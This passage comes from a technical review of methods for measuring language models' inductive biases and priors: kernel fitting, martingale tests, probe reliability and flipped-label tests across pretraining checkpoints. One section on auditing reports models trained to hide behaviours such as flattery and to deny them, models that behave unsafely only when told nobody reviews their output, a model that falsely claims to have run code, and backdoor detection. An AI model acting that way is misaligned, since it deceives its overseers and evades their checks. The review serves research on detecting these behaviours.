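Asking the same question many times would be a more direct check. The two-hypothesis learner should answer A about 90% of the time after a 1 and 63% after a 0. A model that gives the same answer every time is not sampling, regardless of where its chain ends up.

### Inferring a preference for smooth curves

Another way to estimate a prior is to work out what learners with different priors would predict and find which learner the model most resembles. This doesn't require the model to sample. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) did this for numerical functions in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts listed up to 49 pairs of numbers, X and Y, and asked for the Y that goes with a new X.

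The learners they compared with the models are Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its kernel determines how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated, given the distance δ between them. Akata and colleagues used two main kernels. With a length scale of 1, they give these correlations:

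- Matérn ½: exp(−δ)
- squared exponential: exp(−δ²/2)

The kernel of a Gaussian process acts as its prior, because it determines which functions are likely before any data are observed. Functions from the Matérn ½ kernel are jagged at every scale, while those from the squared exponential kernel are very smooth. With a length scale of 1, the correlation between function values at inputs 0.1 apart is 0.905 under the Matérn ½ kernel and 0.995 under the squared exponential. A longer length scale makes either kind of function change more slowly.

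After seeing some pairs, a Gaussian process predicts the next Y with a normal distribution that has mean μ and variance σ². The log-likelihood of the language model's answer ŷ is then

log p(ŷ) = −½ log(2πσ²) − (ŷ − μ)²/(2σ²).

The kernel with the highest average is the estimate of the model's preference. This estimate makes sense only for models that can do the task, as the Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters could. Their errors generally approached those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, and were well below those expected from copying the Y of the nearest X. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters beat copying, and it did so only occasionally.

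For functions of one variable, the answers of all three Qwen3 models were most likely under Matérn ½ and least likely under the squared exponential. The order changed with more variables. For example, the 14-billion-parameter model's answers on smooth functions of four variables had a total log-likelihood of −14,300 under the squared exponential and −16,800 under Matérn ½.

Akata and colleagues warn that the method itself favours jagged functions, which the model appeared to prefer in the one-variable result. A Gaussian process that expects jagged functions makes vaguer predictions, so it is penalised less when an answer is far from its predicted mean. Suppose that two kernels predict the same mean and the model's answer is 0.3 away from it. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, the log-likelihoods are −3.1 and −0.2, so the vaguer kernel scores higher even though its mean is no closer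 to the answer. The researchers confirmed the problem by replacing the language model with a Gaussian process that used the squared exponential kernel. Their analysis wrongly assigned its predictions to the Matérn ½ kernel.

They then corrected for this by adding the same extra variance, estimated from the data, to every kernel's predictions. After the correction, the base models' answers were more likely under the smoother kernels, although this depended partly on the functions tested. Within the squared exponential kernel, the answers were still more likely under shorter length scales. This is some evidence that the models' priors favor functions that change quickly, but there is little evidence that they favor jagged ones.

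### Does post-training change the preference?

Akata and colleagues next trained the models on smooth functions drawn from the squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 8, under which the models' answers had been least likely. They used either SFT or reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate predictions. The table gives the average log-likelihood per answer under that kernel, before training and after 2,000 steps.

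| Qwen3 model and test functions | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, jagged | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, jagged | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

The variance problem matters less here because each row uses the same kernel and the same kind of data. A model that had acquired a general preference for smooth functions should resemble the smooth process more on both kinds of test function. Reinforcement learning had this effect in both models. SFT increased the resemblance only for the smaller model on smooth functions, and reduced it for both models on jagged ones. Akata and colleagues suggest that SFT overfitted to the training functions.

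Even the reinforcement-learning result has another possible explanation. If training merely made the answers less erratic, they would move closer to the predictions of any sensible learner. Akata and colleagues suspect that this happened when they trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers became more likely under every kernel. The experiment shows that post-training can change how a model extrapolates from numbers in a prompt, but it doesn't cleanly separate a new prior from better arithmetic. (Nor, as its authors acknowledge, do number prompts show how the models learn in conversations with users.)

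### Does a model use the prior it states?

Asking a model for its prior would be much simpler. Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025), in *AutoElicit*, tested whether the answer would match the prior the model uses in context. They used linear models for medical prediction, in which each feature, such as a patient's age, has a coefficient that sets how much the feature raises or lowers the prediction. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo for its best guess of each coefficient and its uncertainty, using 100 wordings of the task, and combined the answers into a stated prior.

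To find the prior in use, they told the same language model to make predictions as a linear model would, and gave it 25 random sets of feature values with no demonstrations. They fitted a linear model to its predictions and recorded the coefficients. They repeated this five times for each of the 100 wordings and treated the resulting distribution of coefficients as the in-context prior.

The two priors differed on all five medical datasets. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, the difference was 0.15 for thyroid disease, 0.18 for heart disease, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.38 for diabetes and 0.39 for urinary infections. The in-context priors were often centred near zero, which means the model made little use of the information it had output about the features. Capstick and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-turbo contained the knowledge but did not apply it in its predictions.

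They also tested whether the model updated its in-context prior correctly. They used Bayes' rule to update that prior on 25 real cases, gave the model the same cases as demonstrations, and compared the two resulting distributions. These agreed for diabetes but not for heart disease. On the other datasets the test was uninformative, either because the model stopped behaving like a linear model once it saw demonstrations or because the data were private and could not go into a prompt.

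GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and newer ones may be more consistent. But an elicited prior is always conditional on the prompt, so it may also vary with how one asks for it. Kim and Radicchi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for explicit probabilities over choices of travel, restaurants and products, and the results led them to question whether every model has a single fixed prior. Yan and colleagues got different trustworthiness priors from their chains when they changed the player's persona.

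### Is in-context learning Bayesian at all?

All of these methods use Bayes' rule to interpret the answers. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested that assumption without needing to know the prior. If the order of the data doesn't matter, as with coin flips, a Bayesian learner must have the martingale property:

p(next item | data) = p(item k steps ahead | data), for every k.

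Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips. It can predict the next flip immediately, or it can first generate 25 more flips and then predict the one after those. The generated flips contain no new information, so over many repetitions the average of the later predictions should equal the immediate prediction. If it differs, the model is in effect treating its own generated flips as evidence.

Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With 50 real coin flips and 25 generated by the model, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more common with 100 generated flips. On draws from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a text version about patients' symptoms. The researchers concluded that in-context learning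 is not Bayesian.

However, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that sensitivity to order doesn't simply refute the Bayesian account, since the size of the departure matters and can be measured as extra prediction error. In their tests, the models' predictions were closer to those of a Bayesian learner than to those of a learner that copies the observed frequencies, especially when there was little data. This helps in measuring priors, because a learner that only copied frequencies would have no prior to find.

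Some apparent failures to update may be due to bad priors. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reaches that conclusion from experiments with biased coins. *BayesBench* (2026) found more mixed results over 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became too confident. After eight heads in ten flips, a Bayesian learner that began with a uniform prior would give heads a probability of 9/12, or 0.75. But the prompt told the models to predict the next flip, and the best single prediction in that case is "heads". Some of the larger models' overconfidence could therefore come from the same tendency to give a best guess that distorts the chains.

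Falck and colleagues' tests also used artificial data. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in context. Its average probabilities shifted during roughly the first five answers, then stabilized. Kim and colleagues note that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it. The early drift makes it harder to measure a prior, because the model's first answer and its settled answers come from different distributions, and either could be taken as the prior.

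In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over eight invented protein classes, the probabilities of various experimental results, and some data. Models that answered without written reasoning were soon far from the correct posterior, while recent models that reasoned first, such as Gemma-4-31B, got almost exactly the right answer. This shows that these models can calculate with a prior they are given, but not that their answers reveal the prior they inherited. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related probabilities in separate chats, more than half of the sets of answers were inconsistent for almost every model and type of error tested. Within one chat, inconsistency fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma. Most probes put each test item in a separate prompt, so there may be no single prior that fits all the answers.

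### What survives if it isn't

The scores from underspecified demonstrations remain valid because they describe a model's behaviour whether or not it follows Bayes' rule. Calculations built on these scores are less reliable. Counting the counterexamples needed to change a model's answer assumes that each one has the same effect wherever it appears in the prompt, and order effects violate that assumption.

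A chain of answers can also settle into a fixed long-run distribution that doesn't reflect any prior. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) considers a related procedure in which a model repeatedly redraws one variable given the others. If every answer always has some chance of appearing, the procedure has exactly one long-run distribution. That distribution matches a coherent set of beliefs only if the model's conditional probabilities are compatible with one another. In practice, some answers may be so unlikely that a chain stays near its starting point for as long as anyone runs it, which would look just like GPT-4o-mini's behaviour with coins.

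An elicited prior can still be useful if it predicts decisions that were not used to elicit it. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 play as player B after seeing one earlier exchange, and predicted how much it would return. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.161 with a uniform prior and 0.119 with the elicited prior. A prior taken from human players, with no information about GPT-4.1, gave an error of 0.127. Most of the improvement therefore came from knowing roughly how people play the game, and only a small part came from measuring GPT-4.1 itself.

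## How can one tell that a probe measures a stable property of the model?

One demanding test of a probe is to use it to forecast decisions that played no part in the measurement, as Yan and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. Checks that take less work should come first, because a probe that fails them is unlikely to forecast anything. The table lists five checks in a sensible order.

| Check | What the experimenter does | Error it catches |
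|---|---|---|
| Equivalent prompts | Repeats the probe with other wordings, orders, label words and random seeds | The score depends on one particular prompt |
| Equivalent datasets | Uses different texts that pit the same two rules against each other | The score depends on quirks of the texts |
| Neutral demonstrations | Removes the link between the feature and the label | The demonstrations create the bias |
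| Known ground truth | Runs the probe on models whose bias is already known | The probe misses real biases or reports absent ones |
| Advance prediction | Writes down the expected result and the analysis first | The experimenter picks a favourable analysis afterwards |

### Repeating the measurement

The easiest way to repeat a measurement is to send exactly the same prompt again. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this even at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token, because rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that with one run per prompt, an experimenter can't separate random noise from a model's particular reaction to that prompt.

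The next step is to change things that shouldn't matter. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses three small edits (typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms) and treats a fully reworded prompt as a new instrument that needs its own validation. That is reasonable for someone who will always use the same prompt, but a claim that a model prefers sentiment to topic covers every fair wording. When a probe is used to measure inductive bias, its result therefore has to hold under full rewordings too.

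Some prompt changes aren't fair tests of stability. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with "positive" and "negative" names one of the rules, whereas using A and B leaves the film and restaurant reviews as ambiguous as before. Moving the demonstrations can also affect the answers. Across ten open models, Cobbina and Zhou got the most stable and accurate answers with the demonstrations at the start of the prompt, gaining up to six points of accuracy.

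Single answers are noisy even when the prompt is identical. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice. The two answers matched 70.5% of the time and had a correlation of 0.55. For another 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, each model's average answer was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.915.

Rewording the prompt can't reveal a problem with the texts themselves, such as unusually enthusiastic film reviews, because every version contains the same reviews. Repeating the probe with reviews of books and hotels would show whether the preference for sentiment also appears there. It may not, because scores from two sentiment datasets, discussed in the next section, correlated at only 0.43.

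### How unreliable scores hide real relations

When a probe compares models, its reliability is the share of the variance in their scores that comes from real differences between them:

reliability = σ²_models / (σ²_models + σ²_error).

Suppose the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.10. If the models' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.10, the reliability is 0.5. If their standard deviation is 0.20, the reliability is 0.8, even though the probe is no more precise. A probe can therefore rank very different models well but similar ones poorly.

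Low reliability also weakens correlations between the probe and anything it should predict:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of probe × reliability of outcome).

If two measurements have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a perfect correlation between the true scores appears as √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, and a true correlation of 0.5 appears as about 0.32. This formula assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to each other and to the true scores. If both measurements use the same flawed prompt, shared errors can raise the observed correlation instead.

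The outcome used to validate a probe is sometimes less reliable than the probe itself, and a weak correlation between the two is then little evidence against the probe. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) randomly split human raters in two and compared each half's average ratings by occupation. The typical correlation was 0.049, which implies a reliability of about 0.093 for the full set of ratings. Under the assumptions behind that estimate, even a perfect measure of the underlying scores would correlate with the ratings at only about 0.30.

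Averaging over equivalent prompts helps. If one prompt has reliability r, the average of k equally good prompts has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Averaging four prompts that each have a reliability of 0.5 gives a score with a reliability of 0.8. If the outcome's reliability is also 0.8, the highest correlation one could expect rises from 0.63 with one prompt to 0.80 with four.

Dividing an observed correlation by the ceiling corrects it for unreliability, but the result is too high if the reliabilities are underestimated. Suppose the probe's reliability is 0.5 and the other measure's is 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.40 then becomes 0.63, but if the experimenter underestimates the probe's reliability as 0.3, it becomes 0.82. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that underestimated reliabilities inflated the corrected correlations for human personality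 scales. Reports should always give the uncorrected correlation alongside the corrected one.

High reliability doesn't establish what a score means. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire whose five scales had reliabilities between 0.93 and 0.97, but the models' self-descriptions didn't match their behaviour.

### Does the prompt reveal the bias or create it?

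If every version of a prompt pairs short texts with one label, the model may learn from every version to use length, and the score will be very reliable. In Schoch and Ji's experiments, Llama 3 8B learned the link between length and label even when texts in the two classes differed by only about three tokens on average. In a family of models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, susceptibility did not consistently rise or fall with size.

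In a sense, every set of ambiguous demonstrations creates the behaviour it measures, since a model has no reason to label short reviews 1 until a prompt includes examples that fit that rule. But the model can inherit a tendency to pick length over other features that fit the labels equally well.

Neutral demonstrations, in which both labels have the same mix of review lengths, help to separate associations the model already had from those the demonstrations created. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns label 1 to 70% of short test reviews after demonstrations in which the short reviews had that label. The figure is 50% after neutral demonstrations and 30% after demonstrations with the pairing reversed. In that case, the demonstrations created the association between short reviews and label 1. If the three figures were 70%, 68% and 66%, the model would have had the association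 before it saw the demonstrations.

Both patterns occur in practice. In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Llama 3 8B's stereotypes about occupations correlated at 0.90 or more with those it showed before any prompting, whether the demonstrations supported the stereotypes, contradicted them or did neither. That looks like a bias the model already had, although a correlation compares only the pattern across cases and can stay high even if the overall level of bias changes. In *Bias and Reliability in Learning-Style Inference from Student–AI Dialogues* (2026), labelled examples reversed GPT-4o's tendency to classify students as "reflective" rather than "active" learners. With the examples, it correctly identified 55 of 80 active learners but only 30 of 73 reflective ones.

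Neutral demonstrations can also hide a model's bias. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 200 examples in which length predicted the class, and the model came to rely on length. Sixteen randomly chosen demonstrations then counteracted the bias. These had correct labels and varied lengths, so they were evidence against the length rule. Sixteen demonstrations with the opposite pairing of length and class made the model follow that pairing instead. It is therefore worth running the test items without demonstrations as well.

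### Testing for a known world model

Researchers can test a probe against ground truth by training a model on data generated by a rule they chose. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated orbits that obeyed Newton's laws and tested whether it had acquired a bias towards Newtonian mechanics.

The inductive bias probe starts from a postulated world model, which consists of a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The experimenter creates a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state, perhaps by labelling each board 0 or 1 at random. The model being tested adapts to that dataset and predicts outputs for new inputs. The experimenter repeats this with many datasets, starting from the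 original model each time.

As with the ambiguous reviews, no single prediction is right or wrong, so the evidence is in the pattern across datasets. If m_D(x) is the prediction for input x after the model has adapted to dataset D, the two scores for binary outputs are

R-IB = P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], for inputs in the same state,

D-IB = 1 − P[m_D(x) = m_D(x′)], for inputs in different states.

R-IB is high if the model treats equivalent inputs alike, and D-IB is high if it distinguishes inputs that differ. Both are needed because a model that always answers 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

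The orbital model had 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, and predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. For the probe, Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, with outputs that were a linear function of the Newtonian state (masses, relative positions and velocities). They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compared its predictions with those of an oracle that received the state directly. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

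They also fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r² for two masses a distance r apart. A program then searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different, meaningless formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including one, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), that doesn't include distance. When applied to the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

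The comparison with the oracle is a little unfair because the oracle received the planets' masses. The transformer couldn't infer a small planet's mass from positions, since that mass barely affects the planet's own orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced the problem by revealing two force values for each test orbit, which leaves only the distance to vary. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with masses drawn from the same range, and its force law was still wrong. Missing masses alone therefore probably don't explain the failure.

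In Othello, the models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.458 for such pairs and 0.625 for boards with different legal moves. The models therefore seemed to have learned something other than the board, so evidently one can't determine a model's bias just by knowing the rule behind its training data.

These experiments changed the models' weights, so they don't show what the same models would do with examples in a prompt. The probe's definition allows either kind of adaptation, and Vafa and colleagues also ran a small in-context test with o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and gave the force at ten of them, without identifying the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems and one quantity, and the models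 date from 2025.

An in-context probe can still use the design. For the film and restaurant reviews, the experimenter would write many prompts and randomly choose whether praise is labeled 1 or 0 in each. If the model uses sentiment, it will give a praised film and a praised restaurant the same label in every prompt, whichever label that is; if it uses topic, it will give them different labels. Randomizing the labels removes any advantage from a habitual link between praise and the digit 1.

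One would also have to vary the number of demonstrations. When Vafa and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples from 10 to 500, the Othello transformer's R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578 and its D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853. A score at one dataset size may not describe the model at another.

### Can a probe recover a planted bias?

One way to test a probe is to use it on small networks trained on artificial text, where the correct prior is known. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) trained networks on equal amounts of text from five random processes, so the correct prior for each process was one fifth. They estimated the networks' priors by fitting a formula based on Bayes' rule to how predictions improved with more in-context examples. The estimates were noisy but roughly equal across the five processes.

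An estimate of equal priors can easily arise by accident, and a logistic curve with no prior fitted the data about as well. Fine-tuning the networks on only one of the processes gave better evidence. With enough fine-tuning, the estimated prior shifted abruptly to that process, and larger networks needed more fine-tuning. But the examples in each prompt all came from a single process, so the experiment didn't test ambiguous demonstrations.

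Auditing researchers have planted more realistic behaviours in models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% when it had a tool that generated varied texts for the model to continue.

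A run counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right. Every target model had something to find, so the recovery rates have no matching false-alarm rate. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), the investigator's instructions also state that the model has a planted preference, so the investigator may well name one in a model that has none.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) did include clean models, in five trained pairs. One model in each pair behaved badly, for instance by failing to warn users of obvious dangers, but only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its responses. The other model did not behave badly even then. Ten kinds of prompting attack produced the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates in both.

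They then fine-tuned both models on 450 blatant examples of the behaviour, updating only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour came to show it more strongly than its twin. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, which is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. Training 5% of the parameters in the model's fine-tuning adapter produced 64% of the effect of training them all, compared with 0% for angry outbursts or recommending hard drugs. However, it is easier to show that a model clearly differs from a known control than to judge a single unfamiliar model, which would require a cut-off.

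*ICLScan* uses demonstrations as a probe to find backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to malicious behaviour. It puts a few examples of a new trigger in the prompt and measures how often the model obeys it. Models that already have a backdoor are especially likely to obey. Flagging every model whose rate exceeded a threshold gave precision (the share of flagged models that had a backdoor) and recall (the share of backdoored models that were flagged) close to 1.

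A backdoor is a planted response to a trigger, not an inductive bias. No study appears to have planted an inductive bias and then measured how often ambiguous demonstrations detect it, and how often they falsely indicate it in models where it was not planted. The experiment that trained SmolLM2 to stop copying came close, but the behavior it removed was closer to a mistake than to an inductive bias, and it gave no false-alarm rate.

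The missing experiment would require fairly few resources. Researchers could make 40 copies of a small open model and fine-tune 20 of them on tasks in which length and meaning conflict and length always determines the label. They would fine-tune the other 20 on the same texts, with labels that depend on neither feature. They would then use a separate test to confirm that the first group had acquired the preference for length, since results from the Othello models show that this can't be assumed. Finally, someone who didn't know which group each copy belonged to would run the probe on new texts, using a cut-off already chosen on other clean copies.

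If the probe flagged 16 of the 20 biased copies and two of the 20 clean ones, its recovery rate would be 80% and its false-alarm rate 10%. Those rates could still be too poor in practice. If five in every 100 real models had the bias, the probe would flag four of them along with nine or ten clean models. Copies with weaker training would show how strong a preference must be for the probe to detect it.

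### Fixing the prediction first

Kane and colleagues chose seven AuditBench models for a further test using preregistered criteria, based on how clearly each model showed its behaviour before any fine-tuning. This stopped them from choosing the models on which their method worked best, but it also excluded models whose behaviour was faint. The share of parameters to train is harder to set in advance. Most of the five original behaviours separated best when 3–10% of parameters were trained, but laziness separated best at 10–50%. An auditor who tried every share and reported the best one would find differences between identical models by chance.

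A prediction should also state the direction of the result. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better inductive bias scores learned new Othello tasks better. They give correlations from 0.46 to 0.97, without signs, between task performance and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). Their published scores reproduce the 0.97, but in the opposite direction, with larger errors for models with a higher ratio. Much of that correlation comes from one untrained network with a ratio of about 23, while the other nine models range from 1.4 to 4.5. If they had predicted that higher ratios would go with smaller errors, this result would have counted against the probe.

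## Which in-context biases come from pretraining?

A reliable probe can show that a model has a bias, but not where the bias came from. Comparing released models rarely settles this, because they may differ in several ways. For example, outsiders can't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference between the base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-3. To show that pretraining caused a bias, researchers need a model with published training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They can use the checkpoints to see when the bias appeared and to repeat only part of the training with altered data.

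Swapping fine-tuning data between models helps show which biases come from pretraining, but only partly. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on both models' instruction data, using several random seeds. If a bias stays with the pretrained model through the swap, it must come from something before fine-tuning. That could be the architecture as easily as the text, since the researchers didn't change the pretraining data.

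### Editing the data and training again

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a more complete experiment in *Rewriting History*. Researchers start from a checkpoint with its saved optimiser state and retrieve the exact documents the model was trained on next, in order. They edit the documents they suspect and repeat that stretch of training. The new model should differ from the original next checkpoint only because of the edits. They also test it on questions the edits shouldn't affect, in case the new data made it worse at everything.

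The match is imperfect. Results still varied when Nadkarni and colleagues repeated the same stretch with identical data. They attribute the variation to noise from spreading the work across many chips, so they ran each condition three to five times.

In one case study, Olmo 2 models read sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and had to say who "she" was. The models were more accurate when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the profession. The researchers then switched the pronouns to the other gender in documents that mentioned the relevant professions, within a short stretch of early pretraining. This reduced the bias in both the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models. The result is good causal evidence about a bias, but not about in-context learning, because the prompts contained no demonstrations.

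Another of their case studies shows that such an explanation can be incomplete. They removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, from the stretch of training data just before the model learned it. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer, so something besides those documents also helped the models learn the facts.

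### Flipped labels

A flipped-label test measures how strongly a model relies on what it learned in pretraining when the prompt contradicts it. Every demonstration that praises a film has the label "negative", and every complaint has the label "positive". The prompt then gives a new review that praises a film. A model answers "negative" if it follows the demonstrations and "positive" if it relies on the usual meaning of the words. These demonstrations clearly favour one rule, unlike the ambiguous film and restaurant reviews, so the test measures resistance to evidence.

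*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) made the flipped-label test well known. Wei and colleagues used 16 demonstrations per class and scored answers against the ordinary labels, so low accuracy meant a model had followed the flipped ones. Averaged over the tasks, text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer. The original GPT-3 models fell no lower than about 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override meanings learned in pretraining emerges with model size.

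The study's best evidence came from Google's PaLM models, which differed only in size. The lowest PaLM score was 31%, while the instruction-tuned versions never got clearly below 50%. These comparisons isolate the effects of size and of instruction tuning fairly well. They can't show which pretraining data made the ordinary labels so hard to override, because all the PaLM models were trained on the same text.

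The conclusion about size has also weakened. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks. The number of demonstrations matters too, so a model that seems unable to flip its labels may just need a longer prompt. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed eight flipped demonstrations on 52.6% of items from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. One demonstration lowered its accuracy on sentiment by only 5 to 10 points, while eight lowered it by more than 40. Bigelow and colleagues found that a model needed many more examples to flip sentiment labels than to adopt a persona.

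### Six tests during pretraining

All of those results describe finished models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran flipped-label tests and five others on checkpoints from throughout pretraining. It used the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus, another model family with open data. According to an earlier version of the paper from May 2026, Olmo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints and Apertus just over 40. The study compared only checkpoints from general pretraining on shuffled data, leaving out the later training on selected material.

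Each test contrasts a shallow answer with the one that the researchers count as real generalisation.

| Test | Prompt | Shallow answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped Answer | Texts with swapped labels | The ordinary label | The swapped label |
| Repetitive Answer | Problems that all have the same correct answer | That answer again | The solution to the new problem |
| Successive Answer | Problems whose correct answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on | The next in the series | The solution to the new problem |
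| Truthy Answer | Obviously true and obviously false claims, correctly labelled | Whether a new claim sounds true | Whether it is true |
| Intuitive Answer | A trick question without demonstrations | The tempting mistake | The correct answer |
| Multi-hop Persona QA | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | None defined | Further facts about that person |

Repetitive, Successive and Truthy Answer use underspecified demonstrations. In one version of Successive Answer, the prompt might begin with 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3. Both "do the arithmetic" and "add one to the last answer" fit. If the next problem is 68 − 60, the first rule gives 8 and the second gives 4. For most of the tests, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so a model could not fail because of bad formatting. They averaged the results over four random seeds, which determined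 the demonstrations used.

On this arithmetic test, Olmo 3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Each interval was 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining up to that point. Wen and colleagues call such reversals "mode-hopping" and found them across their tests and in both model families.

The smaller models were often consistently shallow. On a letter-counting version of Repetitive Answer, Olmo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. When the demonstrations flipped the labels on IMDB, a set of full-length film reviews, small models kept to the ordinary labels while large ones often followed the demonstrations. In the persona test, Olmo 3 32B identified Hitler from scattered facts in about 90% of cases from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on further questions about him swung between 20% and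 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. The test has only five questions per person, so a single question can move the score by 20 points.

Fine-tuning the checkpoints gave unstable results too. The researchers trained them on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. This training made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers and others slightly less likely.

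### Are the reversals real?

Wen and colleagues ran ten ordinary benchmarks on the checkpoints, including sentiment classification with correct labels. The scores were stable, so a checkpoint that fails Successive Answer has not lost its general abilities. The stable scores are also evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, noisy evaluation.

The choice of metric could also exaggerate a small change. If the probability a model gives the correct answer falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on every item, its accuracy drops from 100% to 0%, but the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers moves only from 0.02 to −0.02. The researchers plotted that difference as well, and the reversals remained.

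A third possibility is that the optimiser keeps overshooting, so the model's behaviour fluctuates from one update to the next. To test this, they restored the optimiser's saved state and trained Olmo 3 32B for one more step, at various batch sizes and learning rates. The answers barely changed. A single step can't rule out a slower oscillation over many steps, so they also averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should smooth out such an oscillation. Averaging reduced the reversals but didn't eliminate them.

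Wen and colleagues suggest instead that general solutions compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. The data in each stretch of pretraining may then determine which solution the model uses. This is a little surprising, because shuffling should make the stretches similar. If documents average 1,000 tokens, a stretch of 20 billion tokens contains 20 million documents. A type of document that makes up one in 10,000 would appear about 2,000 times, and the count would typically vary by only about 2% between stretches. For such small differences to move a score from 81% to 0%, the two solutions would have to be very closely balanced.

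### Little agreement between datasets

Scores on different datasets mostly don't move together, although the word "mode" suggests that the whole model switches from one way of answering to another. Across checkpoints, performance with flipped labels on SST-2 and IMDB had a correlation of only 0.43, even though both datasets consist of film reviews. The correlation between sentiment and topic datasets was close to zero. Agreement was higher in larger models, but usually still low.

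Unreliable measurements could produce such weak correlations. To check this, Wen and colleagues had Claude write two paraphrased versions of each review dataset, and scores on different versions of the same dataset were strongly correlated. The measurements are therefore repeatable, so the disagreement between SST-2 and IMDB is probably real. They suggest that IMDB's longer reviews contain more words like "happy" and "sad", which push the model back toward the ordinary labels. Since a checkpoint can resist flipped labels on one set of film reviews and follow them on another, neither score measures a general tendency to follow the labels in the prompt.

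### Steering a bias with data

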